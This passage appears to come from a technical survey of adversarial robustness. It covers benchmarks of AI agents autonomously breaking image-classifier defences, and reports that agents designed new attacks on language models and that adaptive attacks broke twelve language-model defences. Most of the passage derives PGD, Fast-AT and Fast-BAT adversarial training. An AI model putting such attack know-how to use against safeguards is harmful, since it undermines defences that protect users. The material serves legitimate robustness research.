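| Obtaining a gradient | 22 |
| Working FGSM attack | 13 |
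| Working multi-step attack | 11 |

Most failures happened before any attack began. The agent failed at the first stage on 20 defences, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. At the later stages, the main obstacle was a gradient that existed but gave no useful direction for the attack, and the agent did not find a fix. Once FGSM worked, the multi-step attack nearly always did too. The defences' average accuracy was 63.5% under attack, compared with 85.8% on unchanged images.

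The course exercises were much easier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 (75%), but only about 13% of the research implementations. The agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Giving it the paper that described the defence did not help. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack on the benchmark does not settle whether a defence works, since they may have run some defences with poor settings.

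These scores are for models from early 2025, and agents have since gone beyond applying known attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that designed new attack algorithms against language models by repeatedly proposing a method, testing it under a fixed compute budget and revising it. Their attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though the agents did significantly worse without access to the code of earlier attacks. The paper proposes such automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. Language-model defences have needed rigorous testing as much as image defences did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks, some by people and some by algorithms, that fully or largely broke 12 well-known language-model defences.

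## The min-max problem and the gradient of a maximum

An attack such as PGD finds a damaging perturbation for each training example. The learner must then change the weights θ to reduce the worst-case loss, which requires the gradient of a maximum. In practice, researchers hold the perturbation fixed and differentiate the loss at the perturbed input, as if it were ordinary training data. This shortcut gives the right gradient under conditions that deep networks only partly satisfy.

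### The training loop

For one example, write the worst-case loss as

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Mądry and colleagues treat robust training as a saddle-point problem. The inner maximisation computes φ at the current weights, and the outer minimisation lowers the average of φ over the training set. If φ(θ) is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the model gives the correct class a probability above one half for every perturbation within the budget, so none of them can cause an error. PGD only gives a lower bound on φ, so a low loss under PGD does not prove that φ is low.

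The training loop has five steps:

1. Draw a small random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, start from a random point in the ball and run PGD with θ fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at each perturbed input, treating the perturbation as a constant.
4. Average these gradients over the batch and move θ a small step against the average.
5. Repeat with a new batch, attacking the updated network from scratch.

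On CIFAR-10, PGD took 7 steps of 2/255 within a perturbation limit of 8/255, so each weight update needed eight gradient computations instead of one. On MNIST, it took 40 steps of 0.01 within a limit of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues did not restart PGD within a batch, because each example gets a new random start each time it comes up.

### Results from 2017

The loss on adversarial training examples fell fairly steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Mądry and colleagues took as evidence that the loop was solving the min-max problem. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean test digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, they trained two networks, one ten times as wide as the other, in three ways. All entries are percentages of test images classified correctly, with a budget of 8/255.

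| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, standard | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide, standard | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

These figures are now history, though those for the PGD-trained networks held up fairly well under AutoAttack.

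The networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD, although they did better on FGSM images than on clean ones. They had learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces.

Mądry and colleagues argue that robustness needs a larger network, because a boundary that keeps whole balls of inputs on the correct side is more complicated than one that separates single points. On MNIST, they started with a network whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubled its size. The small networks learned to classify digits under standard training, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. The CIFAR-10 results support the argument less strongly, because widening the PGD-trained network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1 points.

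The MNIST network was small enough to inspect, and its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so the layer passed on three copies of the image with every pixel below some threshold set to zero. A perturbation has no effect on a pixel that stays below the threshold. But when Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand and trained it normally, PGD still fooled it on every test image.

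Their main evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well enough is the 100,000 restarts, which ended at distant peaks with nearly equal loss. The directions from the image to different peaks were almost at right angles to each other. On the line between two peaks, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point in the ball. However, points with nearly equal loss can lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. With 40-step PGD, using 20 restarts instead of one start lowered MNIST accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

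### Danskin's theorem

The best perturbation usually changes with θ, so treating it as a constant in step 3 needs justification. Mądry and colleagues justified it with a theorem that Danskin published in 1966.

Let S be a non-empty compact set of perturbations (for a set of images, this means closed and bounded). Let g(θ, δ) be a continuous function that is differentiable in θ for every δ in S, with a gradient ∇_θ g that is continuous in θ and δ together. Define φ(θ) as the maximum of g(θ, δ) over S, and let S*(θ) be the set of all perturbations that attain it. Then φ has a directional derivative in every direction h:

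$$\varphi'(\theta; h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

This derivative is one-sided. It gives the rate at which φ changes as θ starts to move along h, and the rate along −h can be something other than its negative. If S*(θ) contains only one perturbation δ*, then φ is differentiable at θ and

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

A small example shows why the gradient of the maximum can be computed with the best perturbation held fixed. Let g = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. For θ near 0.6, the best perturbation is δ = θ, so the maximum is φ(θ) = θ²/2, which has slope 0.6 at θ = 0.6. Holding δ at 0.6 and differentiating g with respect to θ also gives 0.6. The two slopes agree because g is flat in δ at its maximum, so the small change in δ as θ moves leaves the loss unchanged to first order.

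Four premises are needed to conclude that the training gradient is the gradient of φ:

| Premise | Does it hold for a deep network? |
|---|---|
| The allowed set is compact | Yes. The norm ball and the range of valid pixel values are both closed and bounded. |
| The loss has a continuous gradient in θ | Only with smooth activation functions. ReLU and max-pooling units have kinks. |
| The attack returns an exact maximiser | Not in general. PGD can stop at a lower peak. |
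| There is only one maximiser | Unknown, but PGD runs end at many different points with nearly equal loss. |

Mądry and colleagues dismissed the kinks because they form a set of measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one. That argument works for points chosen at random, but an attacker chooses δ by optimisation, which can lead to a kink. If the loss is −|θ + δ|, which two ReLU units can produce, the best perturbation is δ = −θ, where the loss has no derivative.

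The inexact attack is a more obvious problem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply for this reason, and relies instead on the good results of adversarial training in practice. An attack can nearly maximise the loss and still give an inaccurate gradient. In the small case above, an attack that stops at δ = 0.4 reaches a loss of 0.16, close to the maximum of 0.18, but gives a gradient of 0.4 instead of 0.6.

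If an attack stops at a local peak, Mądry and colleagues proposed applying the theorem to a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. The update then lowers the worst loss within that region, but it may leave a higher peak elsewhere in the ball unchanged or raise it.

### The counterexample

Mądry and colleagues also drew a stronger corollary from the theorem, which did not require the maximiser to be unique. It states that if δ is any maximiser and its weight gradient is non-zero, then moving θ against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false, because the step can raise φ however small the learning rate.

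Let h be the gradient at the chosen maximiser. The proof in the 2017 paper correctly shows that φ rises along +h, because h·h is positive and the maximum over all maximisers is at least as large. The error is in then concluding that φ falls along −h. That would follow if φ were differentiable, but the maximum of several functions can rise along both +h and −h.

*Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture course by one of the counterexample's co-authors, gives the simplest case. The maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ in this range is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to θ, so a descent step moves θ to the left. This raises |θ|, as would a step to the right, because θ = 0 is already the minimum.

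In a model with two weights, a step along the negative training gradient can raise the worst-case loss even when another direction would lower it. Suppose two perturbations, A and B, tie for the highest loss, and their weight gradients are a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 1). If the attack returns A, an update along −a with step size η lowers the loss at A by η but raises the loss at B by η, to first order. If the attack returns B, an update along −b lowers the loss at B by 2η but raises the loss at A by η. The worst-case loss therefore rises by η in either case.

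To find a direction that lowers both losses, consider the convex hull of a and b, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Its members have the form

$$\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b=(2\lambda-1,\;1-\lambda),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

The squared length, (2λ − 1)² + (1 − λ)², is smallest at λ = 0.6, which gives the vector (0.2, 0.4). Its inner product with a is 0.2, and with b it is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2, so a step along −(0.2, 0.4) lowers both losses at the same rate, 0.2. A step against the plain average of the two gradients, (0, 0.5), would leave the loss at A unchanged.

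The same construction works for any number of tied perturbations. If the shortest vector in the hull is non-zero, the opposite direction lowers every tied loss and is the direction of steepest descent for the worst-case loss φ. If the shortest vector is zero, as for |θ| at θ = 0, no direction lowers φ to first order.

Under the premises of Danskin's theorem, φ is locally Lipschitz (its slope is bounded near every point) and therefore differentiable almost everywhere. Wherever φ is differentiable, all the maximisers must have the same weight gradient, so the training gradient is correct at almost every θ. However, near ties have much the same effect as exact ones when the step has a finite length. Suppose the loss at A exceeds the loss at B by 0.01. The direction −a is then a descent direction, but a step with η above 0.01 still raises the worst-case loss. Training also tends to produce near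 ties, because lowering the highest peak eventually brings it level with the next.

The PGD restarts suggest that near ties are common in image networks, and Cevher reports the same pattern in the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues used the corrected reading of the theorem to design a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It computes several adversarial examples for each input instead of one, and uses their weight gradients to approximate the direction of steepest descent. Each update therefore requires more computation, and the quality of the direction is limited by the set of perturbations used. Picking the adversarial example with the longest gradient, a rule that Raina and colleagues write down in their account of the theory, is not enough, because in the two-weight case it selects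 b, and a step along −b raises the loss at A.

On CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD training and made networks robust faster in the early stages. The networks in this comparison had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, which suits the theory. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using the mean and variance over the current batch, so the loss on one example depends on the perturbations of the others, and the attacker's problem no longer separates into one problem per example. On networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. In his lectures, Cevher says that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

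A possible reason is that the loop runs a new attack after every update. In the two-weight case, suppose both losses are linear and the attack always finds the higher one, returning A when they tie. The losses then change as follows, in units of the step size η:

| Update | Perturbation used | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A | −1 | 1 | 1 |
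| 2 | B | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | A | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | A | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first update raises the worst-case loss, as the counterexample predicts, but after five updates both losses are lower by one unit. The loop has used A three times and B twice, so the weights have moved by −(3a + 2b) = −(1, 2), which is five times the steepest-descent step −(0.2, 0.4). Alternating between the perturbations has moved the weights in the steepest-descent direction without computing it. A real network's losses are not linear, and PGD may keep missing one of the peaks, so this explains how PGD training could work despite the false corollary but does not prove that it does.

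### Convergence

The theory is simplest when the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss. The worst-case loss is then convex too, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) uses this to show that adversarial training with exact attacks is subgradient descent. A subgradient is the slope of a line or plane that touches the function at the current point and never rises above it. A step against it can raise the loss, but a small enough step brings the weights closer to the best ones, so the method converges with suitably shrinking steps even though the corollary is false.

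A deep network's loss is not convex in θ, and the attacker's problem is not concave in δ, so both training and the attack can stop short of their optima. A weaker guarantee still holds if the loss's gradient in θ changes at a rate of at most L. Adding (L/2)‖θ‖² to the loss then makes it convex in θ for every fixed δ, so φ is a convex function minus a simple quadratic. For such functions, subgradient steps with suitable step sizes reach weights close to a nearly stationary point, where no direction lowers φ quickly. This result requires the attack to find the maximum, but the maximiser need not be unique. It does not guarantee that the loss at the stationary point is low.

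How exactly the attack solves the inner problem therefore matters more for convergence than ties do. Yet *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) observes that researchers had not thoroughly studied how well FGSM and PGD solve it, and that training is hard to monitor without a measure of this. Mathematicians have proved more about simplified networks, often by assuming very wide layers or an attacker who always finds the optimal perturbation.

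Measurements of the weight gradients also show that the outer problem is harder than ordinary training. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022) tracked the gradients' length and their variance across examples during standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Both were higher in adversarial training. When the learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 75, both dropped under standard training, as expected near a minimum, but rose under adversarial training. Ties in the inner maximum may contribute to this, because they can keep the gradient from shrinking near a minimum. The gradient of |θ| is 1 or −1 however close θ is to the minimum, and in the two-weight case the gradient keeps jumping between a and b at any step size.

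High variance among the examples' gradients slows stochastic gradient descent, because an update that reduces the average loss may reduce the loss on few of the individual examples. Dabouei and colleagues limited this variance by shortening any gradient longer than α to length α. Each gradient is then at most 2α from the mean, so the variance cannot exceed 4α². This improved robust accuracy across a range of adversarial training methods. The exact version took 5.06 seconds per update, compared with 0.60 for the usual optimiser, but an approximation took 0.83. Their convergence proof assumes that the average loss is smooth in θ, so it does not cover a worst-case loss with ties.

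### The order of play

In the min-max problem, the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights. If the attacker had to choose first, the learner could do at least as well. The order makes no difference when the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied training in which the classifier and the adversary take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move. They proved that, in a statistical model with robust and non-robust features, this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The game still has exactly one equilibrium in pure (non-random) strategies, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

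A single weak feature can produce such a cycle. Suppose it equals 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker moves it to −0.2 for class +1 and 0.2 for class −1. The learner's best response to these data is a negative weight. The attacker then moves the feature to 0.4 and −0.4, and the learner returns to a positive weight. At equilibrium the weight is zero and the attacker shifts the feature to 0 in both classes, where it carries no information. The loop of Mądry and colleagues takes small steps instead of full best responses, so here the weight would move towards zero from either side and then fluctuate within about one step of it.

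Some games have no pure equilibrium. Suppose the learner must choose between two classifiers and the attacker between two perturbations of one image, and each classifier fails on a different one of the perturbations. The error is 100% if the attacker moves second, whichever classifier the learner picks, and 0% if the attacker moves first. If the learner tosses a coin to pick a classifier, the expected error is 50% against either perturbation, and an attacker who tosses a coin causes an expected error of 50% on either classifier. Together these strategies form a mixed equilibrium. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices, but games with infinitely many choices need further conditions.

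Randomised classifiers can thus be more robust than any deterministic classifier available to the learner, but only if the attacker cannot see or predict the random draw. An attacker who can submit the same image five times, with a new coin toss each time, has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Randomising also helps only because neither classifier can handle both perturbations. If a larger network could handle both, the learner would have no reason to randomise.

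## The bilevel formulation and single-step training

Multi-step PGD adds a lot of computation to adversarial training, so faster methods use a single attack step. The resulting perturbation may be far from the worst one, in which case Danskin's theorem does not apply because it requires an exact maximiser. A bilevel formulation covers this case because it allows the attacker to have an objective other than maximising the learner's loss.

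### Two players with separate objectives

A bilevel problem nests one optimisation problem inside another and gives each its own objective. In adversarial training, the learner solves the upper-level problem and the attacker solves the lower-level one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta, x+\delta^*(\theta), y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

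Here ℓ_atk is the attacker's objective and δ*(θ) is the attacker's best response to the weights θ, with a separate response for each training example. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed this formulation for robust training. If ℓ_atk = −ℓ, minimising ℓ_atk is the same as maximising the learner's loss ℓ, and the bilevel problem becomes the min-max problem.

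Any other choice separates the two objectives. For example, the attacker can maximise the negative margin, as in training methods built on the BETA attack. In *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) changed the learner's objective instead, because a network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 can have a robust accuracy of 49% overall but only 14% on its weakest class. Their learner weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/r), so with r = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 2 get weights of 0.27 and 0.73. They report a gain of 3.5 points in accuracy under PGD, mostly on the most vulnerable examples.

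### The total gradient

When the learner changes θ, the loss changes for two reasons. The network treats the same perturbed input differently, and the attacker responds with a different perturbation. The chain rule gives one term for each:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*(\theta))=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)+\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*)$$

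The first term, the direct term, is the gradient that ordinary adversarial training uses. The second, the implicit term, multiplies the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation by the implicit gradient dδ*/dθ, which measures how fast each pixel of the response changes with each weight.

The implicit term is zero if δ* exactly maximises the learner's own loss and varies smoothly with θ. The term sums, over pixels, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel times that pixel's implicit gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, we can check one pixel at a time that this product is zero. If the change to a pixel lies strictly between its limits, the slope is zero, since otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by adjusting the pixel. If the change is at a limit and moving past it would raise the loss, a slightly different θ leaves it at that limit, so the implicit gradient is zero.

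Under an ℓ2 budget, the gradient at a maximiser on the boundary points straight out of the ball, while the maximiser can only move along the surface. These directions are perpendicular, so their inner product is again zero.

Zhang and colleagues state that the implicit term is generally nonzero when the attacker has a budget, even if ℓ_atk = −ℓ, because the input gradient need not be zero on the boundary. This is true of the approximate solutions that real attacks return, but not of an exact, smoothly varying maximiser. The optimality conditions in their derivation imply that the input gradient at such a maximiser lies only in directions in which the constraints prevent the attacker's response from changing, so the implicit term is zero.

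The loss θδ − δ²/2 from the discussion of Danskin's theorem illustrates the different cases. Here θ is a single weight and δ is a change to a single pixel, between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss in θ is δ, and its slope in δ is θ − δ.

| Attack | θ | Response | Direct term | Implicit term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximiser, inside the limits | 0.6 | δ = θ | 0.6 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.6 |
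| Exact maximiser, at a limit | 1.5 | δ = 1 | 1 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 1 |
| One gradient step of size 0.5 from δ = 0 | 0.6 | δ = θ/2 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.45 |
| One sign step of size 0.3 from δ = 0 | 0.6 | δ = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 × 0.3 = 0 | 0.3 |

The single gradient step does not reach the maximum, so neither factor of its implicit term is zero. The step gives δ = θ/2, which is also the exact best response of an attacker who maximises θδ − δ² instead of the learner's loss. An inexact attack therefore creates the same difficulty as an attacker with a different objective.

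Including the implicit term raises the gradient from 0.3 to 0.45, closer to 0.6, the slope of the true worst-case loss. This improvement is not guaranteed for a deep network. The sign step has no implicit term because a small change in θ does not change the sign of the slope.

### Free and Fast adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues introduced free adversarial training in 2019. One backward pass through a network can compute the gradients with respect to both the weights and the pixels, so free training uses the same pass to update the weights and the perturbation. It repeats this several times on the same batch and keeps the perturbation from one repeat to the next. It makes correspondingly fewer passes through the training set, so the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training. However, each perturbation comes from gradients at slightly older weights, so the attacker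 no longer moves after the learner.

Fast adversarial training (Fast-AT), which Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed in 2020, computes a new perturbation for every batch but takes only one step, from a random point δ₀ in the ball:

$$\delta=\Pi\Big(\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)\big)\Big)$$

The usual step size α is 1.25ε. Fast-AT computes two gradients per weight update, one to find the perturbation and one to update the weights, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. It also saves time by using lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which lets training finish in fewer epochs.

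The random start has a large effect on the perturbations. Suppose a pixel's gradient is positive and its starting change is drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]. After a step of 1.25ε and the projection, the change equals ε with probability 62.5%, and otherwise lies between 0.25ε and ε. Its average size is 0.86ε, whereas plain FGSM always uses the full ε.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy against the single-step attack used in training stays high. This happened to the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. Fast-AT delays catastrophic overfitting but does not prevent it. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that Fast-AT's accuracy under PGD fell sharply once ε exceeded 8/255, unless they stopped training early. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported the same failure in 2020.

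They attributed it to the loss surface becoming strongly curved within the ball. Single-step training minimises the loss at the point where the step lands. It can do this by lowering the loss throughout the ball, or by bending the loss surface so that the step overshoots the peak, as FGSM did on the one-dimensional loss δ − 5δ². In the second case the peak remains, and an attack with more steps can find it.

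Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the curvature by gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the input gradients at x and at a random point in the ball around x. A value of 1 means that the gradients point in the same direction. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 1 at the start and −2 at δ = 0.3, so the cosine is −1. Their remedy adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as the alignment falls. It works but is slow, because the penalty contains gradients and training requires differentiating them.

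Alignment drops sharply when catastrophic overfitting occurs, but this does not prove that the drop causes the overfitting. Zhang and colleagues used another method to train networks with almost the same alignment as the penalised networks but higher robust accuracy. They suggest that high alignment may be necessary but not sufficient to avoid catastrophic overfitting.

Random noise is the other common remedy, as in the random start of Fast-AT. It prevents the network from fitting to a single fixed corner of the ball, and it shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Noise also seems to explain a disagreement about training with two PGD steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this method suffered from catastrophic overfitting when the attack started at the unperturbed image, while Zhang and colleagues, who used a random start, found it resistant.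 With one step, however, the noise in Fast-AT is not enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting at large budgets.

### Fast-AT as a linearised problem

Fast-AT does not maximise the learner's loss, so Zhang and colleagues looked for an attacker's problem that it does solve exactly. Let z be the starting perturbation and s the sign of the input gradient at z. Written as a maximisation, the problem is

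$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; s\cdot(\delta-z)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\delta-z\|_2^2$$

The first term increases as each pixel moves in the direction of its gradient sign, and the second penalises distance from z. Completing the square turns the objective into a constant minus (λ/2)‖δ − (z + s/λ)‖². The best response is therefore the allowed perturbation closest to z + s/λ, which is the projection of a single sign step of size 1/λ from z. Setting z = δ₀ and λ = 1/α gives the Fast-AT attack.

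Even though this objective differs from the learner's loss, the implicit term in the total gradient is zero at almost every θ. This is because the random start δ₀ does not depend on θ, and the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. The weight update of Fast-AT therefore uses the total gradient of the linearised problem, except at weights where the sign of some pixel's gradient flips. At those weights the perturbation jumps, and the loss can jump with it, but the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues think a strong convergence guarantee for Fast-AT is unlikely.

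### Fast-BAT

Their own method, fast bilevel adversarial training (Fast-BAT), replaces the sign s with the gradient itself. The same completion of the square now gives

$$\delta^*(\theta)=\Pi\Big(z+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,x+z,y)\Big)$$

For ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues set 1/λ to 5000/255, or about 20. Starting from z = 0, a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 moves by 5/255 and stays inside the ball. A pixel with a gradient of 0.01 would move by 50/255, so the projection cuts this to 8/255. Unlike a sign step, this response changes gradually with θ, except where a pixel reaches its limit.

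The limits on the pixels are linear constraints, so Zhang and colleagues could derive the implicit gradient from the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems. The general formula needs the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. They simplified it by assuming that the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels are zero, on the grounds that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. With ℓ_atk = −ℓ, the result for pixel i is

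$$\frac{d\delta_i^*}{d\theta}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla_\theta\,\dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial\delta_i} & \text{if the pixel is strictly inside its limits}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if the pixel is at a limit}\end{cases}$$

Ignoring the second derivatives reduces accuracy only slightly. Including them raised accuracy under PGD from 48.83% to 49.13% but made each epoch about a third slower. The difference in accuracy was also small for networks with smooth activation functions.

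Each weight update then combines the direct and implicit terms:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha_1\nabla_\theta\,\ell-\frac{\alpha_2}{\lambda}\sum_{i\ \text{inside}}\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\delta_i}\,\nabla_\theta\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\delta_i}$$

The chain rule requires α₁ and α₂ to be equal, but Zhang and colleagues set α₂/λ to 0.1α₁, which makes α₂ about 1/200 of α₁ at 8/255. They chose a separate rate to control the error from multiplying two noisy derivatives. Fast-BAT therefore follows the direct term plus a small fraction of the implicit term, rather than the total gradient.

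The sum in the update is also the gradient, with the perturbation held fixed, of half the total squared slope of the loss with respect to the pixels inside their limits. With these settings, the training step is the same as if 0.05 times the total squared slope were added to the loss. Fast-BAT's implicit term therefore amounts to a mild penalty on steep slopes at the pixels that the attack has not pushed to their limits, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as needing no explicit regularisation.

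The choice of starting point z turned out to be important. Zhang and colleagues compared four choices on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255:

| Starting point z | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step without the sign | 68.16 | 27.69 |
| One sign step of size 0.5ε | 75.30 | 19.42 |
| Uniform random noise | 43.42 | 21.25 |
| Random corner of the ball | 62.19 | 16.5 |

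When started from uniform noise, as Fast-AT is, Fast-BAT suffered from catastrophic overfitting and did about as well as Fast-AT (44.15% and 21.83%), so the implicit term is not enough to prevent this failure. The recommended version starts with a gradient step and adds a second one, so it is also a stronger attack. Its starting point z depends on θ, but the formula for the implicit gradient treats z as fixed.

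### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer network, for 20 epochs with each method and tested it with AutoAttack. For each network, the perturbation budget was the same in training and testing, and they kept the version from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training method | Clean (%), 8/255 | AutoAttack (%), 8/255 | Clean (%), 16/255 | AutoAttack (%), 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
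|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39 | 41.87 | 44.15 | 12.49 | 23.1 |
| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 79.71 | 43.24 | 58.29 | 17.97 | 75.3 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97 | 45.19 | 68.16 | 18.79 | 61.4 |

At 8/255, Fast-BAT gains 3.3 points of robust accuracy over Fast-AT, loses 2.4 points of clean accuracy and takes 2.7 times as long. At 16/255, it leads gradient alignment by almost 10 points in clean accuracy, but the two differ by only 0.8 points under AutoAttack. Fast-AT's clean accuracy varied widely across runs at this larger budget, with a standard deviation of 7.27 points. Choosing the best epoch favours methods that collapse late in training, so these figures understate how badly Fast-AT can fail.

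Two-step PGD with a random start computes two attack gradients, as Fast-BAT does, but has no implicit term. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.73% at 8/255 and 15.40% at 16/255, more than three points below Fast-BAT's in both cases. The two methods also differ in their starting points and in Fast-BAT's use of unsigned steps, so the comparison does not show how much the implicit term contributes. The sweep over α₂ doesn't show this either, because its robust accuracies largely repeat those from a sweep over λ in which Zhang and colleagues changed α₂ and λ together.

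Seven-step PGD was still the most robust method, with 47.05% accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 22.99% at 16/255, but it took 121.5 minutes to train, compared with 20.5 for Fast-BAT and 7.7 for Fast-AT. Free training took 24.5 minutes and reached only 39.39% and 0.91%. On ImageNet, with ε = 2/255, Fast-BAT had 44.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.43% for Fast-AT, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 60.18% compared with 60.90%. Catastrophic overfitting is less of a problem at such a small budget, so there is less room for improvement.

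### The random start

The random start raises an objection to calling Fast-AT a bilevel method. The weights θ in a bilevel problem determine the attacker's problem and therefore the best response, but Fast-AT's response also depends on δ₀, which the algorithm redraws each time. Two draws at the same θ give different linearised problems with different solutions, so no single lower-level problem describes the attack.

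The formulation can be repaired by averaging the learner's loss over the draws:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta_0}\big[\ell(\theta,\delta^*(\theta,\delta_0))\big]$$

The linearised derivation then holds for each draw separately. But the learner now minimises its average loss against many weak attackers, and a low average loss does not rule out a high loss at the worst perturbation. The objection therefore affects what the method can guarantee more than how it computes its updates.

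### Newer solvers

When the two objectives differ, the total gradient can jump at weights where a pixel reaches its limit. In the small example, suppose the attacker maximises θδ − δ² while the learner's loss remains θδ − δ²/2. The attacker's best δ is θ/2 until θ reaches 2, and stays at 1 after that. The slope of the learner's loss rises to 1.5 just before θ = 2, then drops to 1. Sow and colleagues avoid such kinks with a log-barrier, a penalty that grows without bound near the limits and so keeps every pixel strictly inside them.

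In *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*, Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025) instead smooth the kinks with randomness. Their solver, DS-BLO, adds a random linear term q·δ to the attacker's objective. In the small example, this moves the kink from θ = 2 to θ = 2 + q. The probability that the kink falls exactly at any given θ is zero, and averaging over q replaces the sudden drop in slope with a gradual one. Unlike in Fast-AT, the averaging is part of the problem the method is designed to solve.

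DS-BLO also evaluates each gradient at a random point between the old and new weights, because the gradient can still change very quickly. Khanduri and colleagues prove that DS-BLO reaches weights where some weighted average of the gradients at nearby points is small. Their proof requires the attacker's objective to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The linearised problem in Fast-BAT satisfies this condition because of its quadratic penalty, but the negative loss of a deep network generally does not.

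They compared DS-BLO with PGD training, TRADES and an earlier bilevel solver called Perturbed Inexact GD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Each entry is the robust accuracy, in per cent, of an 18-layer network, and the DS-BLO entries are the best of three noise levels.

| Dataset and budget | PGD training | TRADES | Perturbed Inexact GD | DS-BLO |
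|---|---|---|---|---|
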